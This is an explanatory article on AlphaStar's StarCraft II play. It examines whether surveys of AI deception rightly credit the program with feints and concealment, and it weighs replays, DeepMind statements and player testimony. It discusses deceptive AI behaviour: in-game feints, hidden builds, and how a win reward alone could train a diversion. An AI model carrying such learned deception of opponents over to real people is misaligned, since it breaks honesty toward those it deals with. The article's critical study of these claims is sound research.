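# Feints, decoys and hidden builds by AlphaStar in StarCraft II

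## StarCraft II, AlphaStar and the surviving record of its games

AlphaStar is a computer program that DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, built to play StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game from Blizzard Entertainment. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, October 2019) that it had reached Grandmaster, the highest of the game's seven leagues, with each of the three playable sides. Programs had already beaten champions at chess and Go, but in those games both players see the whole board. StarCraft players see enemy units only where their own units or buildings have vision. This rule, called the fog of war, lets players trick each other.

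A feint is a visible move meant to make the opponent defend one place while the real attack or gain comes elsewhere. A decoy is a unit, or the image of one, that the opponent mistakes for something else or wastes fire on. A hidden build is a building or technology that the opponent does not discover before it matters. Surveys of deception in AI systems have credited AlphaStar with learning to feint, but they cite little evidence for it. Checking the claim requires some knowledge of the game, of which of AlphaStar's three quite different versions played, and of which match records still exist.

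### How the game works

In a standard competitive match, two players each pick one of three races: the human Terran, or the alien Protoss or Zerg. Each race has its own units and buildings and calls for different strategies, so professionals tend to specialise in one. Both players begin with a small base and a few workers, who gather the resources needed for more workers, new buildings, soldiers, and research that unlocks better soldiers. A player loses when their last building is destroyed. Both players give orders continuously rather than taking turns, and a game typically lasts roughly ten minutes but can last up to an hour. Each player must run an economy while controlling what may be hundreds of units. Players call managing the economy "macro" and closely controlling units "micro".

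Money is short early on, and much of the game depends on how players spend it. A player who buys workers will be richer in five minutes but has almost nobody to defend the base now. A player who immediately buys soldiers can kill that opponent, but falls badly behind if the attack fails. A player who invests in technology has a small army until the technology is ready. Each plan loses to some other plan, which is why DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January blog post that introduced the program, compared the game to rock-paper-scissors.

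Players memorize build orders, the sequences in which they construct their first buildings and units. An experienced opponent who sees two or three of those buildings can often guess the rest, so players scout by sending a unit, often a lone worker, to find out what the other side has and is building.

The Dark Templar, an invisible Protoss soldier, works best as a surprise. Players cannot attack it without a detector, a unit or building that reveals invisible units, and they may lose every worker before one is ready. The plan can therefore win the game outright if the opponent learns of it late. But a player with a detector can easily deal with a few Dark Templars. Because the technology needed to produce them is slow and expensive, the plan is a poor use of money if a scout sees the right building in time.

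Positioning an army raises a similar problem. The army can be in only one place, while a player soon has several bases to guard and more than one way into each. Players constantly exploit this with small raids on workers or buildings, called harassment, which do real damage whether or not the defender's attention is elsewhere. This makes it hard to tell a feint from a raid that happened at the same time as something else.

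### The three versions

DeepMind's demonstration agents were the first to play professionals (an agent here is one trained neural network that plays the game). In December 2018 they won all ten games of two five-game series, played behind closed doors against Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), both of the professional club Team Liquid. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on one map, Catalyst. TLO specializes in Zerg, but DeepMind rated his Protoss at Grandmaster level. It placed MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. The agents trained for another week between the two series. *Replays of Nature paper version* (2019), an unofficial repost of what appears to be DeepMind's own download page, dates TLO's games to 12 December and MaNa's to 19 December. DeepMind's post gives the same date for MaNa's games.

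The two men played several agents with different habits over the ten games, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), the report on Team Liquid's website. One agent built large numbers of Disruptors, which fire a slow explosive charge, while others massed Stalkers, walking ranged units that can teleport a short distance. A trick in one of these games is therefore evidence about the agent that played it, and perhaps not about the others.

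AlphaStar's speed was contentious. DeepMind reported that the agents averaged about 280 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, with an average delay of 350 milliseconds between seeing and acting. Those averages understate AlphaStar's relative speed, because human players repeat many commands to no effect. Five days after publishing, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure looked high because of his rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions sometimes exceeded those of both men. Viewers on Team Liquid's forum complained of Stalkers fighting in three places at once. A player who can win three fights at the same time has less need to deceive an opponent, and an attack from several sides may not be a feint.

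The camera prototype played a single game, which it lost to MaNa live on 24 January 2019 during the broadcast in which DeepMind revealed the December results. This agent had trained for seven days and had to move a camera over the map as a human does, whereas the demonstration agents had a zoomed-out view of everything their units could see. DeepMind put it above 7,000 on its internal leaderboard, measured in Match Making Rating, the scale on which Blizzard ranks players. That estimate deserves some scepticism, because the best agent DeepMind later tested on Blizzard's public servers reached 6,275 after 44 days of training and under tighter speed limits.

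The third version, the ladder agents, played strangers on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service. In July 2019 Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* invited European players to opt in to matches against AlphaStar, without telling them which opponent was the program. Vinyals and colleagues tested three stages of training on all three races: a supervised agent trained only to imitate humans (30 games per race), a midpoint after 27 days of further training (60 games per race), and the final agents after 44 days (30 games per race). Vinyals (2019) gives the same total, 360 games, in *Reporting Summary*, the disclosure form *Nature* requires. Battle.net's matchmaking chose the opponents and picked the maps from the four AlphaStar could play on.

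The final agents reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The supervised agent averaged 3,699, above 84% of those players. The team spread the games over several accounts and computed the final ratings from the match results with Blizzard's probability model. The same method reproduced TLO's real rating to within two points. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, a reprint of *Nature*'s news story, reports that the agents won 61 of 90 games.

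These agents also used a camera, and DeepMind capped them at 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. DeepMind's second post, *AlphaStar* (2019), published on 30 October, explains that one such action can count as up to three on the game's own meter. The cap is therefore 264 agent actions a minute, or as many as 792 on the meter, though Vinyals and colleagues found that the agents' peak rates were well below those of human players. Each agent looked at the game every 370 milliseconds on average and took about 110 milliseconds to react to what it saw. TLO, who advised on these limits, thought that play under them felt very different from January's and not superhuman.

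The secrecy was not complete. Some players noticed three accounts with identical numbers of games, watched the replays and found actions that a human could hardly perform. DeepMind stopped the midpoint test while the rating was still climbing and took more care to disguise the final test. The secrecy makes AlphaStar's tricks harder to study, because opponents who did not know they were playing it had no special reason to write down what had fooled them.

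### How AlphaStar learned

Training had two stages. In the imitation stage, the network behind the ladder agents learned to predict each human player's next action from 971,000 replays of games by players in roughly the top 22%. The team then refined it on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. With each game, the network also received a summary of the human's strategy, listing the first 20 buildings and units plus a tally of what else appeared. Any feints and hidden builds in those games were part of what it learned to copy.

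League training came next. Agents played against a growing pool of rivals and frozen copies of earlier agents, and the main reward was the game's outcome: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The team added smaller, intermittent rewards for following a strategy sampled from human games, and a penalty for drifting far from the imitating network. The team listed no reward for misleading an opponent. If an agent did feint, it either kept the habit from human play or found that similar moves won games, and its final behaviour alone may not reveal which.

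Some agents in the league, called exploiters, only looked for weaknesses, either in the current main agents or in the league as a whole. They could settle on strategies that would fail against other opponents. The team counted around 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at least 70% of the time) that involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 among main agents alone. One would expect exploiters to find surprises that work once, but DeepMind sent only the main agents to Battle.net, so human opponents faced whatever the exploiters discovered indirectly, if at all.

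The demonstration agents were trained in an earlier, 14-day league with somewhat different rules. In that league, DeepMind could give an agent its own objective, such as beating one particular rival or winning while building more of a certain unit. An unusual choice of units in the December games may therefore come from such an objective rather than a plan against TLO or MaNa.

### The surviving records

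Replays are the best evidence. A replay file records every action in a game, and the game program uses those commands to run the match again. Viewers can watch from either player's side, so they can check what a player could see at a given second more reliably than from any written account.

Eleven replays cover the ten demonstration games and MaNa's live win. The demonstration agents had no camera to move, so DeepMind later added camera movements to those ten replays, placing the target of each action on screen to make the games easier to follow. When the camera jumps to a distant raid in AlphaStar's view, the movement comes from this editing and not from the agent.

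Vinyals and colleagues deposited all the ladder agents' online games with the paper in a file named replays.zip, together with the raw match data. Blizzard had promised this in July, in an announcement that PC Gamer quoted in *The StarCraft 2 AI that kicked ass in January*. According to the disclosure form, the team excluded no data, so the games were not chosen for their entertainment value.

DeepMind's January post still offered all 11 replays for download on 24 July 2026, and its October post still linked to the Battle.net games on 3 September 2026, though the files behind these links may no longer be available. The paper's supplementary data is another place to look for the ladder games.

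DeepMind did not publish the games its agents played against one another in the training league. Its analysis drew on about 130 million of these games, but the paper's data availability statement lists only the human replays and the online games. Any account of what the agents did to one another in training therefore relies on DeepMind's own description.

DeepMind's two posts and the *Nature* paper describe training and test conditions. The January post also links to a visualisation of MaNa's second game, which shows the network's input, some of its candidate actions and its predicted result. This is the closest public material to a view of AlphaStar's internal processing, and it covers one of 371 games. Blizzard's *Watch the DeepMind* page presents a video of the January broadcast, with commentary by Artosis and RotterdaM, who are well known for covering StarCraft. They were commenting on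 recordings, except during MaNa's live game. TLO, MaNa and a third professional, Diego Schwimer (Kelazhur), gave short statements to DeepMind. franzji (2019), a member of Team Liquid's forum, linked to a longer video discussion with DeepMind and TLO from BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention.

### Four grades of evidence

These records answer different questions, and it helps to sort claims about AlphaStar's play by where they come from.

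- Stated by DeepMind. For the training, the rewards and the league, no outsider can do better, since only DeepMind has the data. It also had a product to show off. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* records that after the January broadcast people argued over how honestly DeepMind had presented the results, and the clarification about bursts of speed suggests they had some reason to. When DeepMind's staff give the purpose of a move, they are interpreting it, as anyone else would be.

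- Visible in a replay. This is the strongest grade for whether something happened: that a group of Stalkers walked to one base and back, that the defender's army followed, that a building went up where no enemy unit could see it. Anyone with the file can check, provided the claim names the game and preferably the minute. The file holds commands, though, and no reasons for them.

- Reported by a player or commentator. MaNa is the best witness to whether MaNa was fooled. He is a much weaker one to why the network did what it did. Viewers are weaker still: on Team Liquid's forum, on the evening of the broadcast, one found AlphaStar's strategies "rather poor" while another praised its decision-making as amazing, after the same games. TLO belongs partly to the first grade, because he is a co-author of the *Nature* paper and advised on the agents' limits.

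- Asserted later without naming a game. Here belong the survey sentences about feinting. Nobody can check such a sentence directly; one can only follow its citation back. If that leads to a replay, a DeepMind statement or a player's account, the claim takes the grade of what it finds there. If it leads to another survey, the claim is no better off than before.

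## Fog of war: what AlphaStar and its opponents could see

Any claim that AlphaStar feinted or hid a building depends on what each side could see at that moment, since the opponent must notice a feint but not a hidden building. DeepMind published a field-by-field list of what the network received for the ladder agents. For the demonstration agents, little is public beyond a few sentences in a blog post.

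### What the game passed to the network

At each step, AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties from the game program, rather than a picture of the game, through what DeepMind calls the raw interface. For the ladder agents, according to Vinyals and colleagues, the list held up to 512 entries, with fields such as type, owner, health, position and current orders. It came with a coarse map of 128 by 128 squares, which showed the height of the ground, whether each spot was currently visible, who owned whatever stood there, and whether any units were under attack.

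The game applied the fog of war before passing observations to the network. The network received no entry for an enemy unit that AlphaStar's own units and buildings could not see. The map did mark which areas were hidden, so the network could in principle tell an empty area from an unseen one.

A player can hide an army again by walking it out of sight, but once an opponent has seen a building, the game keeps showing them a snapshot of it as it last looked. The ladder agents received these snapshots too, flagged as such. A snapshot does not update, so if the owner cancels the building in the fog, the old image stays until the opponent looks there again.

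DeepMind's post on the demonstration agents mentions only visible units, not snapshots. Those agents also read the raw interface, so they probably received snapshots.

The demonstration agents' zoomed-out view gave them the details of every visible unit on the map at once. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, this was not a maphack, a cheat that removes the fog. DeepMind notes that its visualisation of MaNa's second game shows MaNa's view for the audience, and that the agent had no access to it.

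MaNa had vision of all his own bases too, but he could inspect only one of them at a time. DeepMind points out that its agents "switched context" about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals, but an agent received the details of every visible unit whether or not it was acting in that part of the map. A diversion could therefore work on a demonstration agent only by drawing its units away, while against MaNa it could also draw away his attention.

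The camera prototype lost this advantage, and it could direct its actions only at what was on its screen.

The ladder agents had a less strict version of the same limit. Their camera covered a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units. They could still select their own units anywhere and give some orders outside the camera view, but they couldn't order buildings there. The information they received about the enemy depended on the camera's position, roughly as it does for a person.

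| Enemy unit or building | What the ladder agents received | What a human player sees |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, on camera | A full entry, with type, health and position | The unit itself |
| Visible, off camera | Owner, position and display type | A coloured dot on the minimap |
| Cloaked, on camera, no detector nearby | An entry with most of the information missing | A faint shimmer |
| Cloaked, off camera | Nothing | Nothing |
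| Unit in the fog | Nothing | Nothing |
| Building seen earlier, now in the fog | A snapshot | The building as it last looked |

The display type records how the game is showing a unit, for instance as a snapshot, and is separate from the unit's type. From an off-camera entry, the agent could learn that something hostile stood at a certain spot, but not what it was. To find out, it had to move the camera, and according to DeepMind's October post, every camera move counted towards the cap on actions. A feint can work on a human player in the same situation, when they see dots on the minimap and have to decide whether to look.

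Supervised agents played worse with the camera. In a test by Vinyals and colleagues against Elite, the strongest of the game's ordinary built-in opponents, the agent without a camera won 96% of its games and the agent with one won 87%. TLO noticed the effect when he played against AlphaStar. He said that when he did several things at once, the agent "doesn't always catch everything at the same time".

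The agents kept some advantages over human players. The paper acknowledges that the interface gave them information that a person must infer or remember, such as a visible enemy unit's armour upgrades, the time until its next attack, and units hidden behind others.

Cloaking matters most for surprise. A cloaked unit without a detector nearby leaves a shimmer on the screen, which people often miss. In *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019), a thread on Team Liquid's forum, one poster guessed that even the best players overlook it two times in three. Nobody in the thread had data for this, but top players surely do miss it often. AlphaStar received the shimmer as an entry in a list, so it could not overlook it as a person can, though it could fail to act on it. However, Vinyals said after the January broadcast that early agents received nothing about the shimmer, and that the team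 later added a feature marking a cloaked unit's position. He did not say whether that happened before the December matches.

Seeing the shimmer gave only a warning, since attacking the unit still required a detector. But a plan built on Dark Templars depends mostly on the opponent not being warned. Invisibility probably protected AlphaStar's units better than those of its human opponents.

The ladder agents also went for short periods without seeing the game. Each agent chose in advance when it would next look, usually after a fraction of a second but sometimes after several seconds. Vinyals and colleagues concede that the agents could therefore react late to something unexpected.

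### Remembering what had gone out of sight

Suppose AlphaStar sees six enemy Stalkers near its base, and they then withdraw into the fog. The list of units in its next observation won't include them. If the agent keeps defending against them, it must be relying on its memory.

That memory was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common neural network component that carries a fixed set of numbers from one step to the next and learns which to keep and which to overwrite. *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II* (Yekun, 2019), a set of notes that draws on the paper's supplementary files, gives its size as three layers of 384 units each. DeepMind's David Choi, who shares first authorship of the *Nature* paper, explains in his 2020 master's thesis that the LSTM's state extended the agent's memory through the entire history of the game. The network had that capacity, but nobody programmed it to remember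 Stalkers in particular. Training kept whatever helped it imitate people and then win.

Other researchers have built models that predict the parts of the game state a player cannot see. Gabriel Synnaeve and colleagues published a StarCraft "defogger" in 2018, and *DefogGAN* uses a generative model for the same purpose. The *Nature* paper cites Synnaeve's work but describes no such component in AlphaStar. David Silver, who led the project with Vinyals, said in January 2019 that, unlike poker programs that keep explicit estimates of the opponent's cards, AlphaStar dealt with its opponent implicitly, by learning behaviour that worked.

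This makes AlphaStar's play harder to interpret. Researchers can check a defogger's guess against the real position. AlphaStar produced no such guess, so they can only infer how it accounted for a hidden army from what it did next. The paper's ablations (experiments that remove one component to measure its contribution) do not isolate the memory, so how much AlphaStar relied on it is unknown.

### The value function, which saw both sides

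During training, AlphaStar's value function, which estimated how the game would end, received the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own, so it had information hidden by the fog of war. The policy, which chose actions, received only the agent's own observations.

AlphaStar did not need the value function after training. Vinyals and colleagues state that the agents used the opponent's observations only in training, as does Yekun in notes on the architecture. AlphaStar has 139 million weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) but needs only 55 million of them to play a game. The January post mentions a "centralised value baseline", the usual term for a value function that uses more than one player's view, so DeepMind probably trained the demonstration agents the same way.

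The value function matters because it shapes what the policy learns. After each game, one part of the training nudged the policy in the direction

ρ (G − V(s, z)) ∇ log π(a | s, z)

Here π(a | s, z) is the probability that the policy chooses action a, given everything the agent has observed, s, and the summary of a human strategy, z. V is the result that the value function predicted, and G is an estimate of how the game went after the action. The factor ρ corrects for the difference between the current agent and the slightly older version that played the game. The action becomes more likely in future if the game went better than predicted, so that G is larger than V, and less likely if it went worse.

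A game contains thousands of actions and produces one result, so a poor estimate V assigns credit badly. If the opponent has a large army hidden in the fog, a value function without the opponent's view predicts an even game. When the agent loses, training then penalizes whatever it happened to be doing, even if those actions didn't cause the loss. A value function with the opponent's view already predicts the loss, so training doesn't penalize those actions.

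V also enters the formula through G, an estimate that follows the actual course of the game as long as the next action looks at least as good as average. When the next action looks worse, G uses V in place of the rest of the game.

DeepMind tested how much it helped to give the value function the opponent's information. It trained Protoss agents against a fixed set of opponents, the first ten Protoss league exploiters from the main training run, and measured their average win rate. The agents won 82% of their games with the opponent's information and 22% without it, one of the largest effects in the paper.

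The test used one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and far fewer opponents than the league contained. Access to the opponent's view made learning much more effective within a limited amount of training, but an agent without it might have caught up with more training. The test did not measure hiding or feinting.

The following point about concealment is an inference that DeepMind does not draw. Suppose an agent builds a Dark Shrine, the building that unlocks Dark Templars, and an enemy worker sees it. The policy's input shows at most that a worker came by. But if the value function's input from the opponent's observations included the discovered building, and if it had learned from earlier games that a discovered Dark Shrine usually leads to a bad outcome, its estimate could fall at that moment. Training would then directly penalize the actions that let the worker in. Otherwise the estimate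 would fall minutes later, when the Dark Templars met a detector.

This way, training could have taught the policy to place buildings out of the way and to kill scouts early. The policy would not need to see through the fog to learn these habits.

This is uncertain because the paper does not say which of the opponent's observations the value function used. Its input may have included everything on the opponent's screen, which would show which of the agent's buildings the opponent had found, or only a tally of the opponent's own units and technology, which would not. The value function would directly reward concealment only in the first case.

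AlphaStar could also have learned to hide buildings by imitating human players or from winning and losing games, so a well-hidden Dark Shrine in a ladder game would be weak evidence that the habit came from the value function.

### How well AlphaStar scouted

The paper reports no measure of scouting, so the evidence comes from people who watched the games.

Reacting to an opponent involves two different skills. The first is noticing an approaching army and meeting it with the right units, which relies on visible information. Few observers doubt that AlphaStar could do this. A poster in the Team Liquid thread listed choosing when to fight among its biggest strengths, because it seemed to judge accurately whether its army would beat the one in front of it. The second skill, finding out which buildings the opponent has and changing one's own plan in response, is harder to learn. Choi describes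 a similar problem with Banshees, Terran aircraft that can turn invisible. To punish an opponent who lacks defences against them, a player must scout for those defences, construct the right buildings in order, research the cloak and then control the aircraft well. Attempting the plan with any part missing is worse than not trying it. An agent that cannot yet do the rest therefore gains nothing by scouting and loses the worker's time.

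The most direct testimony about AlphaStar's scouting comes from Vinyals and TLO, who worked on the project and discussed it in December 2019 on the Pylon Show, a StarCraft talk show. According to a viewer's summary of the episode, they showed AlphaStar checking for a Lair, the building that opens up the Zerg's mid-game technology. They also said that it looked for only a few specific buildings and was worse at scouting than at other things. This account is second-hand, but the admission is more credible because both men had reason to speak well of AlphaStar.

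Outside critics were harsher. One poster in the same thread watched the longest Terran against Zerg game from the ladder and found the unit control excellent but the predictive ability "terrible". He complained that AlphaStar fell for the same trap repeatedly, and rated its decisions at Platinum, the middle of the game's seven leagues. He thought hidden information left too many possibilities for a program to consider. Other critics have said that AlphaStar never found a robust solution to the fog of war. The poster's verdict rests on only one game, and the agents reached Grandmaster with the fog in place. However, strong skills elsewhere could have made up for weak scouting.

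A comment copied into the thread from another website claimed, more specifically, that AlphaStar could not change strategy during a game because it was a collection of specialised agents with no way to switch between them. That fairly describes the December matches, when TLO and MaNa played several agents with different habits, but not the ladder games, where DeepMind tested one main agent per race and left each free to choose its own strategy.

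People on the project disagreed about whether the agents did adapt. Silver said in January that many of the agents reacted strongly to what they observed and changed their mix of units in response. TLO, after watching all ten December replays with MaNa, still thought the agents' choice of units looked like a weakness.

League training, with its wide range of opponents, may explain some of this. DeepMind tested the main agents against 17 strategies kept out of the league, including early flying units and an early attack with Photon Cannons, the Protoss defensive turrets, and the agents' results improved during training. An agent can survive a surprise because it saw it coming, or because it plays in a way that few surprises can punish. Building more workers than a base would normally have, which DeepMind lists among the demonstration agents' discoveries, is a habit of the second kind, because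 a player with spare workers suffers less from a raid that nobody scouted. This is an interpretation, but it would explain why the agents seldom scouted and yet were hard to surprise fatally.

Anyone with the replays can test whether AlphaStar used what its scouts saw by comparing games in which a scout found a certain building with similar games in which it did not. If AlphaStar then played differently, it had used the information. DeepMind's paper does not include this comparison. A worker walking into the enemy base is weak evidence of real scouting, because workers do the same in the human games AlphaStar imitated. Forum members pointed out that it also copied the human habit of clearing small obstacles outside its base, which people do to avoid clicking on them by accident, even though AlphaStar could not misclick that way.

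How well AlphaStar scouted also affects how likely it was to learn to hide things. Concealment helps only against an opponent that scouts and acts on what it finds. If the other agents in the league rarely did so, AlphaStar would have gained very little by hiding a building from them, and any careful concealment in its ladder games would more likely come from the human replays than from the league.

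## Feints: the claim that AlphaStar used them and the evidence for it

A feint works only if the opponent sees it and reacts. A replay can show that the opponent saw a move, then sent defending units one way and took the real damage somewhere else, but not that the move was meant to draw those units away. Several ordinary StarCraft moves look just like feints.

### Moves that look like feints

Suppose a Protoss player has twelve Stalkers, and the opponent has a northern and a southern base. Four Stalkers walk up to the northern base in plain view, and the opponent's army goes north to meet them. The four turn back without firing while the other eight destroy the southern base. If the player sent the four north to draw the army away, this is a feint.

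If the four Stalkers kill ten workers before they leave, the raid is harassment. It would have been worth making even if no defender had come, so the fact that it also pulled an army north is weak evidence of why the player made it. Many raids probably serve both purposes, and the players might find it hard to say which mattered more.

In a flanking attack, both groups go for the same target from different sides. This lets more Stalkers fire at once and leaves the defending army no safe direction to retreat. The defender may well turn to face the wrong group, but both groups are really attacking.

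The hardest case to tell from a feint is an attack that the player calls off. The four Stalkers go north to fight, meet a larger army than expected and retreat. The other eight then attack the south because the defenders happen to be away. A replay of this game could show exactly the same moves as the feint. The problem is serious with AlphaStar, since one forum poster listed choosing when to fight as one of its biggest strengths, and an agent that often approaches a base, meets a stronger army and retreats will make many attacks that look like feints but are not.

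Timing is weak evidence of a feint. If the eight Stalkers set out for the south before the defenders moved, the player was at least not reacting to an opening. Repetition across games would be stronger evidence. An observer with many games by the same agent could check whether its small groups usually stop short of fighting, even where they would have won, and whether they do so mainly when a second group is on its way elsewhere. The December games are poorly suited to this check because TLO and MaNa played several different agents over only ten games. The final ladder agents are better suited, with thirty games available for each.

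### When a diversion wins games

AlphaStar's main reward was for winning, and DeepMind listed no reward for fooling opponents. AlphaStar could still have learned to feint from the reward for winning alone, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose an attack on the southern base with the whole army wins the game 50% of the time. The player can instead send some units north as a diversion. If the defenders go north, the attack in the south wins 70% of the time. If they stay, it wins only 40%, because part of the attacking army is missing. Let p be the probability that the defenders leave. The player's chance of winning with the diversion is

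0.7p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.3p

The plain attack wins 50% of games, and the diversion wins more than that whenever the defenders leave more than one third of the time. If they leave half the time, the diversion wins 55%.

More generally, if the plain attack wins with probability a, the diversion with probability b when the defenders leave, and with probability c when they stay, the diversion pays when

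p > (a − c) / (b − c)

provided that b is larger than a and a is larger than c. The top of the fraction is the price of sending units away for nothing, and the bottom is how much depends on the defenders' choice.

An agent that tried both plans over many games would win slightly more often with the diversion, so training would make the diversion more likely. The network would only need to learn that the agent tends to win when four Stalkers go north, and would not need any representation of what the opponent believes.

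AlphaStar would also have to try the whole plan before it could learn to feint. Sending four Stalkers north and doing nothing in the south just weakens the army, so an agent that tries only half of the plan learns to avoid it. Vinyals and colleagues describe the same problem with aircraft. An agent that knows only how to fight with ground units does worse when it first builds aircraft and uses them naively, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the whole sequence. They therefore started every agent from human replays and penalized it for drifting away from human play. Human players surely feint in some of those 971,000 games, so if AlphaStar feinted, it more likely kept a habit learned from them than invented the move.

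The opponents in the league also learned. If agents that rush north keep losing, they learn to stay, p falls below one third, and the diversion starts to lose games. It remains useful only if the northern group sometimes attacks for real, so that ignoring it is also dangerous. A good feinter therefore makes many real attacks that begin the same way, which is another reason why a single replay is poor evidence.

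DeepMind does not discuss a further complication with the demonstration agents, which trained against agents that, like them, had no camera to move. Those opponents never had to look away from anything, so the league could reward drawing an opponent's units out of position but hardly diverting its attention. If the demonstration agents distracted MaNa, they had probably copied it from humans or done it by accident.

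### Where the claim comes from

The calculation makes it plausible that AlphaStar sometimes feinted, but the surveys make a stronger claim. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023; also published in *Patterns* in 2024) says that AlphaStar's "game data demonstrate that it has learned to effectively feint" and that such deceptive abilities helped it defeat 99.8% of active human players.

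Park and colleagues' only source for the feint is a news article that Kelsey Piper wrote for Vox on 24 January 2019, the day of DeepMind's broadcast. The next day, the blogger pbokelly (2019) quoted its opening in *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game*, a post that borrows Piper's headline. In that passage, Piper writes that StarCraft players make long-term choices with imperfect information, that DeepMind streamed the demonstration on YouTube and Twitch, and that AlphaStar won all but one of its games. She does not mention a feint there. It is unconfirmed whether she described one later in the article, or in which game. Park and colleagues do not name a game either.

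Even if she did, her article would be a reporter's account of a broadcast. According to AI Impacts, DeepMind had kept the December matches secret until that day, so unless it briefed her in advance, she had only hours to look at any replays. A remark about feinting would most likely have come from the commentators or DeepMind's staff. They could have been right, but their remarks would be much weaker evidence than game data showing feints.

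Park and colleagues give much stronger evidence elsewhere in the same survey. Their main example is CICERO, a program Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in conversation. They went through records of CICERO's games themselves, identified one by its number, and printed messages in which CICERO promised to defend England after arranging with Germany to attack it, so readers can check the claim. For AlphaStar, they don't identify a game or a minute, or describe where the troops went. Deception is also easier to check in Diplomacy, because its players make promises in words, whereas the Stalker example above involves no promises.

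The 99.8% figure comes from the *Nature* paper and refers to the ladder agents, which first played the public in July 2019, almost six months after Piper's article. They had trained in a longer league, with a camera and a tighter speed limit. A feint in the January broadcast would therefore not be direct evidence of how the ladder agents earned their rating.

The 99.8% figure is a comparison of ratings, not a count of defeated players. Scientific American reported that defeating 99.8% of the ranked players would have taken nearly 90,000 wins, while the final agents won 61 games. Vinyals and colleagues did not measure how much deception contributed to the rating. Their experiments varied the league, the use of human games, the speed limit, the network's design and the value function's access to the opponent's view, but none of these isolates the effect of feinting.

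Two years later the claim appeared in a new form in another survey with the same main title, *AI Deception*, by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025). The wording shifts from one version to the next:

| Version | What AlphaStar supposedly did | Source cited for it |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, summary | Pretended to move troops in one direction while secretly planning a different attack | Piper's article |
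| Park and colleagues, StarCraft section | Sent forces to an area as a distraction, with no intention of attacking there | Piper's article |
| Chen and colleagues | Manipulated the fog of war to show false troop positions while hiding its real attacks | Two 2019 works by Vinyals and co-authors |

Taken literally, the last version describes something the game does not allow. Players cannot edit what the fog of war shows; they can only move their units into or out of the opponent's sight. A Protoss player can create illusory units, but those would be decoys, and Chen and colleagues do not mention illusions. They may only have meant that AlphaStar showed some troops and hid others, which is an ordinary feint.

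They also write that successful feinting requires strategic foresight and a deep understanding of the opponent's psychology. The invented example suggests that it doesn't, because an agent could learn an effective diversion from wins and losses without knowing anything about the opponent's psychology beyond how often defenders leave.

Neither the text and methods of the *Nature* paper nor DeepMind's January post mentions a feint or describes a diversion by AlphaStar in other words. These are the most likely candidates for the two cited works by Vinyals and his co-authors, since the paper's reference list credits the post to Vinyals. The change of source matters more than the change of wording because a reader who sees the citation will assume that DeepMind reported the feints.

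DeepMind's silence about feints does not prove that AlphaStar never used them. The *Nature* paper is mostly about training and contains little about individual games. The omission from the January post is slightly stronger evidence that it didn't, because there DeepMind listed strategies that its league had discovered, such as building extra workers and sacrificing two Oracles (Protoss aircraft) to disrupt an opponent's economy. DeepMind had also just presented hidden information as one of the great difficulties of StarCraft, so it had good reason to report a clear feint against a professional.

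In the statements DeepMind published, neither professional described a feint by AlphaStar. TLO said that it "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head". MaNa praised its advanced moves and human style of play, and said he had realised how much his own play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

### Candidate feints in the demonstration games

The best-known candidate for a feint is the fourth game against MaNa, the ninth of the ten. VICE's *DeepMind’s ‘StarCraft’ Victory Was as Worrying as It Was Impressive* describes it fairly fully. AlphaStar built a huge army of Stalkers with Blink, their teleport ability. MaNa built Immortals, heavy walkers that normally beat Stalkers. He held off AlphaStar's first attack, then moved out to strike back. AlphaStar split its Stalkers into squads and attacked his army from several sides at once. The squads stepped in and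 out of the Immortals' range, and individual Stalkers blinked to safety when they took damage. MaNa lost his Immortals, about eight in all.

AlphaStar's attack on MaNa from three directions fits the definition of a flanking attack, though it might be mistaken for a feint. All three squads were shooting at MaNa's army in the middle of the map, so the army was not defending the wrong place.

In a weaker sense, each Stalker squad's approach could be called a small feint, because an Immortal that turns towards a squad about to teleport away wastes time while the other squads shoot freely. But every approach also did damage, and an agent that had only learned to keep hurt Stalkers alive would produce the same pattern. By this standard, nearly every skilful fight with Stalkers would include feints, and these approaches are not the secretly planned alternative attacks that the surveys describe.

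MaNa beat back the first attack in that game and then left his base, and AlphaStar could surround him in the open. If AlphaStar had retreated to lure him out, this would be deception, though a feigned retreat rather than a feint in the strict sense. MaNa also admitted during the January broadcast that by this point in the series he had just been playing to survive, so he may have been more willing than usual to see a successful defence as a chance to attack.

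The simpler explanation is that the attack failed. VICE reports that MaNa played well and held it off, and Stalkers should retreat from a line of Immortals. The replay could provide details that VICE's account leaves out. It would support the lure if AlphaStar broke off while it was still winning the fight and its squads were already waiting around the route MaNa later took. Stalkers that left only after heavy losses, and split up once MaNa's army was in sight, would count against it.

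The report on Team Liquid's website, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, mentions complicated flanking actions among the impressive plays, but no diversion. For closer analysis, Irpan (2019), a machine learning researcher who used to follow professional StarCraft, recommended a video by the commentator Artosis and a recording of MaNa's own stream about the matches. MaNa's stream should be the better place to look for a feint, because a feint would have had to fool him and he could see in the replay where he had gone wrong.

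For MaNa's second game, there is also DeepMind's visualisation of the network, which includes its predicted result. If AlphaStar showed a force at one base in that game, a viewer could check whether the prediction improved when MaNa's army went to meet it. An improvement would suggest that the network had learned that such a response was good for it, which a replay alone can't show, although an opening that arose by luck would also raise the prediction.

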